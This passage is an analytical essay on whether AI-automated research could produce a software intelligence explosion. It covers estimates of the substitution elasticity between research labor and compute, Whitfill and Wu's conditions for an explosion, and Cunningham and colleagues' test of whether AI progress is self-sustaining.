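Such ceilings depend on how short of compute laboratories already are, which γ measures. One reader of the Forethought note found a case where the formula seems to give an absurd result. Suppose a single mediocre researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal, has all of a leading laboratory's chips. With σ at 0.67 and γ at 0.5, the formula seems to imply that no workforce could ever go more than four times as fast as this person, which real laboratories obviously do. But γ would be far below 0.5 in this case, because someone with so many chips would gain almost nothing from more of them. If labor were a ten-thousandth of today's, γ would be about 1%, and the ceiling would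 be about 10,000 times the lone researcher's pace, or four times today's pace.

### The estimates converted into ceilings

The next table applies the formula to the main estimates, with γ = 0.5. For the four-lab panel, the ranges are 95% intervals that allow for bad data and the small number of labs. The other ranges show how much the values differ within each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Estimate of σ | Range of σ | Ceiling at the estimate | Ceilings across the range |
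|---|---|---|---|---|
| US factories | – | 0.5 to 0.7 | – | 2 to 5 |
| Davidson's judgment | – | 0.83 to 1 | – | 32 to none |
| Panel, total compute | 2.58 | 0.5 to 4.7 | none | 2 to none |
| Panel, total compute, 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.5 to 3.5 | none | 1 to none |
| Panel, adjusted compute price | 0.89 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 325 | 2 to none |
| Panel, near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | −1.4 to 1.2 | 1 | 1 to none |
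| OpenAI's compute per employee | – | 0.5 to 2.6 | – | 2 to none |
| Interviews about 900 times the labor | 0.64 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 3.5 | 1.5 to 18,000 |

Negative values of σ count as zero here, and a ceiling of 1 means extra labor achieves nothing. For near-frontier experiments, the fixed input is their number, which a laboratory can change by training smaller or larger models.

All four panel intervals run from a ceiling of 2 or less to no ceiling, so although the panel's point estimates differ sharply, its error ranges are consistent with nearly any forecast. Only the factory range is narrow, because Oberfield and Raval measured factories well, but that precision doesn't help if AI research works differently.

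An estimate of σ can also mislead if it is read without the estimate of γ that came with it. The *AI 2027* forecasters' poll of six safety researchers implied a σ of about 0.63, similar to the middle interview answer. But the same answers implied a γ of only 0.12, which raises the ceiling from about 3 to nearly 40.

### Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion

A ceiling on effort limits how fast research can go at any moment. Whether progress keeps accelerating also depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithmic efficiency grows at the proportional rate

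θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ

If φ is 1, constant research effort produces the same percentage improvement every year. Each further percent takes more effort than the last if φ is below 1, and less if φ is above 1. The other exponent, λ, accounts for duplicated work, as before.

Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, labor grows in proportion to A. If σ is below 1, F levels off at its ceiling, so in the long run the growth rate can rise only if φ is above 1. If σ equals 1, F grows like A^(1−γ). If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to A. Each of these three cases has its own condition for an explosion without limit.

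The median assumptions in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) correspond to a φ of 0.75, a λ of 0.6 and a γ of 0.5.

| σ | Condition | Result with these values |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.75, no explosion |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 1.05, a marginal explosion |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.35, an explosion |

The result at σ = 1 is sensitive to the estimates of γ and φ. Raising γ to two-thirds lowers the sum to 0.95. The estimate of φ is uncertain because Forethought derived it through a long chain of adjustments to data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Allowing for more capable models and for improvements after training raised this figure to about 4. Allowing for fixed experiment compute, a fixed scale of hardware and worsening returns lowered it to 1.2, which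 is above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. A 20% error in any one step would be enough to reverse the result.

σ decides the outcome only if φ is below 1 and φ + λ is above 1. At the bottom of Forethought's range, the figure is 0.4 instead of 1.2. If λ is still 0.6, φ is 0.25 and φ + λ is 0.85, so there is no explosion even if labor and compute are strong substitutes. Epoch AI's estimate for the chess engine Stockfish leads to the same conclusion.

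At the other extreme, a φ above 1 would produce an explosion at any σ. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the equivalent of φ is well below 1 in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

### If better software makes experiments cheaper

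The condition for σ below 1 assumes that a fixed stock of chips supplies the same amount of experimentation over time. A reader of Whitfill and Wu's draft objected that when software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs double, so F doubles at any σ. An explosion then requires φ + λ > 1 whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements, and the values above satisfy this easily.

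Whitfill and Wu accepted the point. It assumes that the same improvements make both AI labor and experiments more efficient, which they found fairly reasonable. Another commenter doubted this, because most experiment compute probably goes to training models, while AI researchers run on inference, and expected experiments to get cheaper more slowly. The reader who had raised the objection replied with separate equations for the two, in which φ_cog applies to the efficiency of AI labor and φ_exp to the efficiency of experiments. Whitfill then worked out when these equations produce an explosion. When σ is below 1, AI labor grows explosively if

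φ_cog + λ > 1 and φ_exp + λ > 1

or if φ_cog alone is above 1, the case he and Wu find implausible. Because labor and experiments are complements, the slower one holds back the faster. With φ_cog at 0.75 and λ at 0.6, an explosion requires a φ_exp above 0.4. If cheaper experiments were so hard to achieve that φ_exp was 0.3, unlimited AI labor would not be enough.

When σ is above 1, only one of the two sums has to exceed 1 for an explosion to happen. Whether labor and compute are complements therefore matters only if one kind of efficiency improves easily enough and the other does not. If both do, an explosion happens at any σ, and if neither does, it happens at none (again leaving aside a φ above 1).

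The objection no longer holds if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, because better algorithms then leave the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. The condition for σ below 1 is again φ > 1. A laboratory could avoid this constraint for a while by making its existing models run on less compute instead of training more capable ones, which would let it run more copies and more experiments. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a labor explosion, because the number of AI systems grows but they don't get any smarter. The larger workforce could later work on building better models, but it would then need large experiments again.

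If useful experiments grow with the largest models but more slowly, the exponent κ that describes their growth lies between 0 and 1, and the number a laboratory can run grows like A^(1−κ). The condition for σ below 1 becomes

φ + (1 − κ)λ > 1

With φ at 0.75 and λ at 0.6, an explosion requires κ to be below about 0.58. If useful experiments grow 3.2-fold in size each time the largest models grow tenfold, κ is 0.5 and the condition is met, but if they grow fivefold, κ is 0.7 and it is not. A laboratory's records of how large its decisive experiments had to be could therefore change the forecast more than a better estimate of σ.

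### Large but finite accelerations

These conditions all concern growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and thinks some unmodeled limit will take over first. He emphasizes generation time, or how long an AI system takes to build its successor. If each generation takes at least a few weeks, AI capabilities cannot become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is, but they could still grow faster than any exponential. Most researchers in Forethought's interviews named a similar limit, the time experiments take to run.

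Software also has limits. Forethought guesses that AI systems able to automate AI research could still become between a million and ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as efficient before reaching them. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. This does not require infinite growth, so a σ just below 1 might be enough.

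Suppose AI systems multiply a laboratory's research labor 900-fold, as in the interviews, while its chips stay the same. Before that, its software doubled in efficiency every three months, as Forethought assumes, so a thousandfold gain would have taken two and a half years and a millionfold gain five. With φ at 0.75, λ at 0.6 and γ at 0.5, the growth equation gives these results:

| σ | Pace at the start | Pace after a thousandfold gain | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
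|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2.2 times the old pace | 0.4 times | 2.9 years | 19 years |
| 0.83 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 14 months | 6 years |
| 0.91 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 7 months | 2 years |
| 1 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1.25 | 15 | 100 | 1 month | 1 month |

Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, neither σ = 0.67 nor σ = 0.91 produces an unlimited explosion. For the first thousandfold gain, however, σ = 0.91 is closer to σ = 1, since both compress two and a half years of progress into well under one year. The difference between them becomes large only later. A millionfold gain takes two years at σ = 0.91 and six months at σ = 1.

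At σ = 1 the pace of progress also keeps rising, while at σ = 0.91 it jumps to 5.5 times the old pace and then falls. This difference might not matter to a society trying to adapt in the first year, but it would matter a great deal by the third. Progress accelerates only while labor's output elasticity is above (1 − φ)/λ, or about 0.42. With 900 times the labor, that elasticity is 0.5 at σ = 1, but only 0.34 at σ = 0.91 and 0.20 at σ = 0.83.

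The calculation leaves out the time needed to train each generation of models and any limit on how far software can improve, so the bottom row is implausible. A laboratory could hardly train enough successive models in a month to improve its software a millionfold. The calculation also assumes that an experiment always needs the same amount of compute. If better software reduced that amount, progress would be faster in every row where σ is finite, and the gap between the rows would narrow.

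Forethought's simulations give about a 60% chance that software improvements compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they compress more than ten. The assumed initial speedup ranges from 2 to 32, which includes some severe compute bottlenecks at the start. But the simulations assume that σ is 1 throughout, so compute does not become a tighter bottleneck as AI labor grows. The chances would be lower if σ were below 1.

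### If σ changes during the takeoff

σ may change during a takeoff. Whitfill has suggested that σ could start above 1 and later fall below 1, in which case progress would accelerate and then fizzle out. This could happen if AI researchers first used up the easy ways to save compute, such as fixing bugs and stopping bad runs early, and were left with questions that only large experiments can answer. The panel's lower estimate for the years since 2020 is consistent with a falling σ but too imprecise to confirm it.

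Davidson expects σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, to rise because laboratories would reorganize around abundant labor. A takeoff would then start slowly and speed up once they found methods that need fewer experiments, so a slow start would be weak evidence against an explosion. If σ is falling instead, an early surge would be weak evidence that an explosion is coming.

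Acceleration can also stop for reasons unrelated to experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that end when AI improves only some of the algorithms a model depends on. If two processes each use half the compute and AI improves one until it needs almost none, overall efficiency only about doubles. Some improvements also have natural limits, such as code that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can at most become twice as fast. An outsider could easily mistake the end of a spurt for a compute bottleneck.

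### A forecast from today's gains

Cunningham and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by asking only whether AI progress is self-sustaining at its current level. To answer this, they need a local elasticity, which is how much research effort rises when AI models get slightly better, but not σ or the rest of the production function. In their model, σ matters only later, as experiment compute runs short.

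They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress sustains itself if one extra index point leads to enough additional research to produce at least one more point, with no growth in compute or human staff. The condition is

(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The index rises by 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a doubling is worth about 4.5 points. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. The threshold is then 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so under these assumptions, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

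For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering tasks. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They conclude that AI progress was probably not self-sustaining over this period, although they think the return per point is rising.

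The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and they note that research effort rises by less than labor productivity. With γ at 0.5, four times the labor raises research effort 1.6-fold at σ = 0.5, 2-fold at σ = 1 and 2.25-fold at σ = 2. Over 16 points, these gains average about 3%, 4% and 5% per point. All are far below 15%, so the value of σ hardly matters for this question.

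However, averaging over 16 points could hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19% before correcting for fixed compute and about 9% after correcting for it at σ = 1.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, as they assume, the threshold falls to about 7% at the highest estimate and rises to about 42% at the lowest. It would also rise if research effort is growing faster than they assume, which is likely now that OpenAI uses so much more of its research compute for coding inference. If effort grew fivefold a year, the threshold would be about 23%.

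Two other assumptions are harder to check. The return to research equals the ratio of growth rates only if algorithms have been improving at a steady rate, which would no longer hold if AI started to accelerate research. The 6.5 comes from the effect of more training compute on the index, so it applies to algorithms only if better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements work best at large scale, which is evidence against this second assumption.

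*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* draws a less definite conclusion from historical trends. With compute and staff held fixed, its model produces an explosion in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about how fast AI systems become more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, and uncertainty about σ for only 2%. But σ here measures substitution between research tasks, and it never exceeds 0.83 in the simulations. Because the model leaves out experiments, the 2% is not evidence that experiment compute would be a minor constraint.
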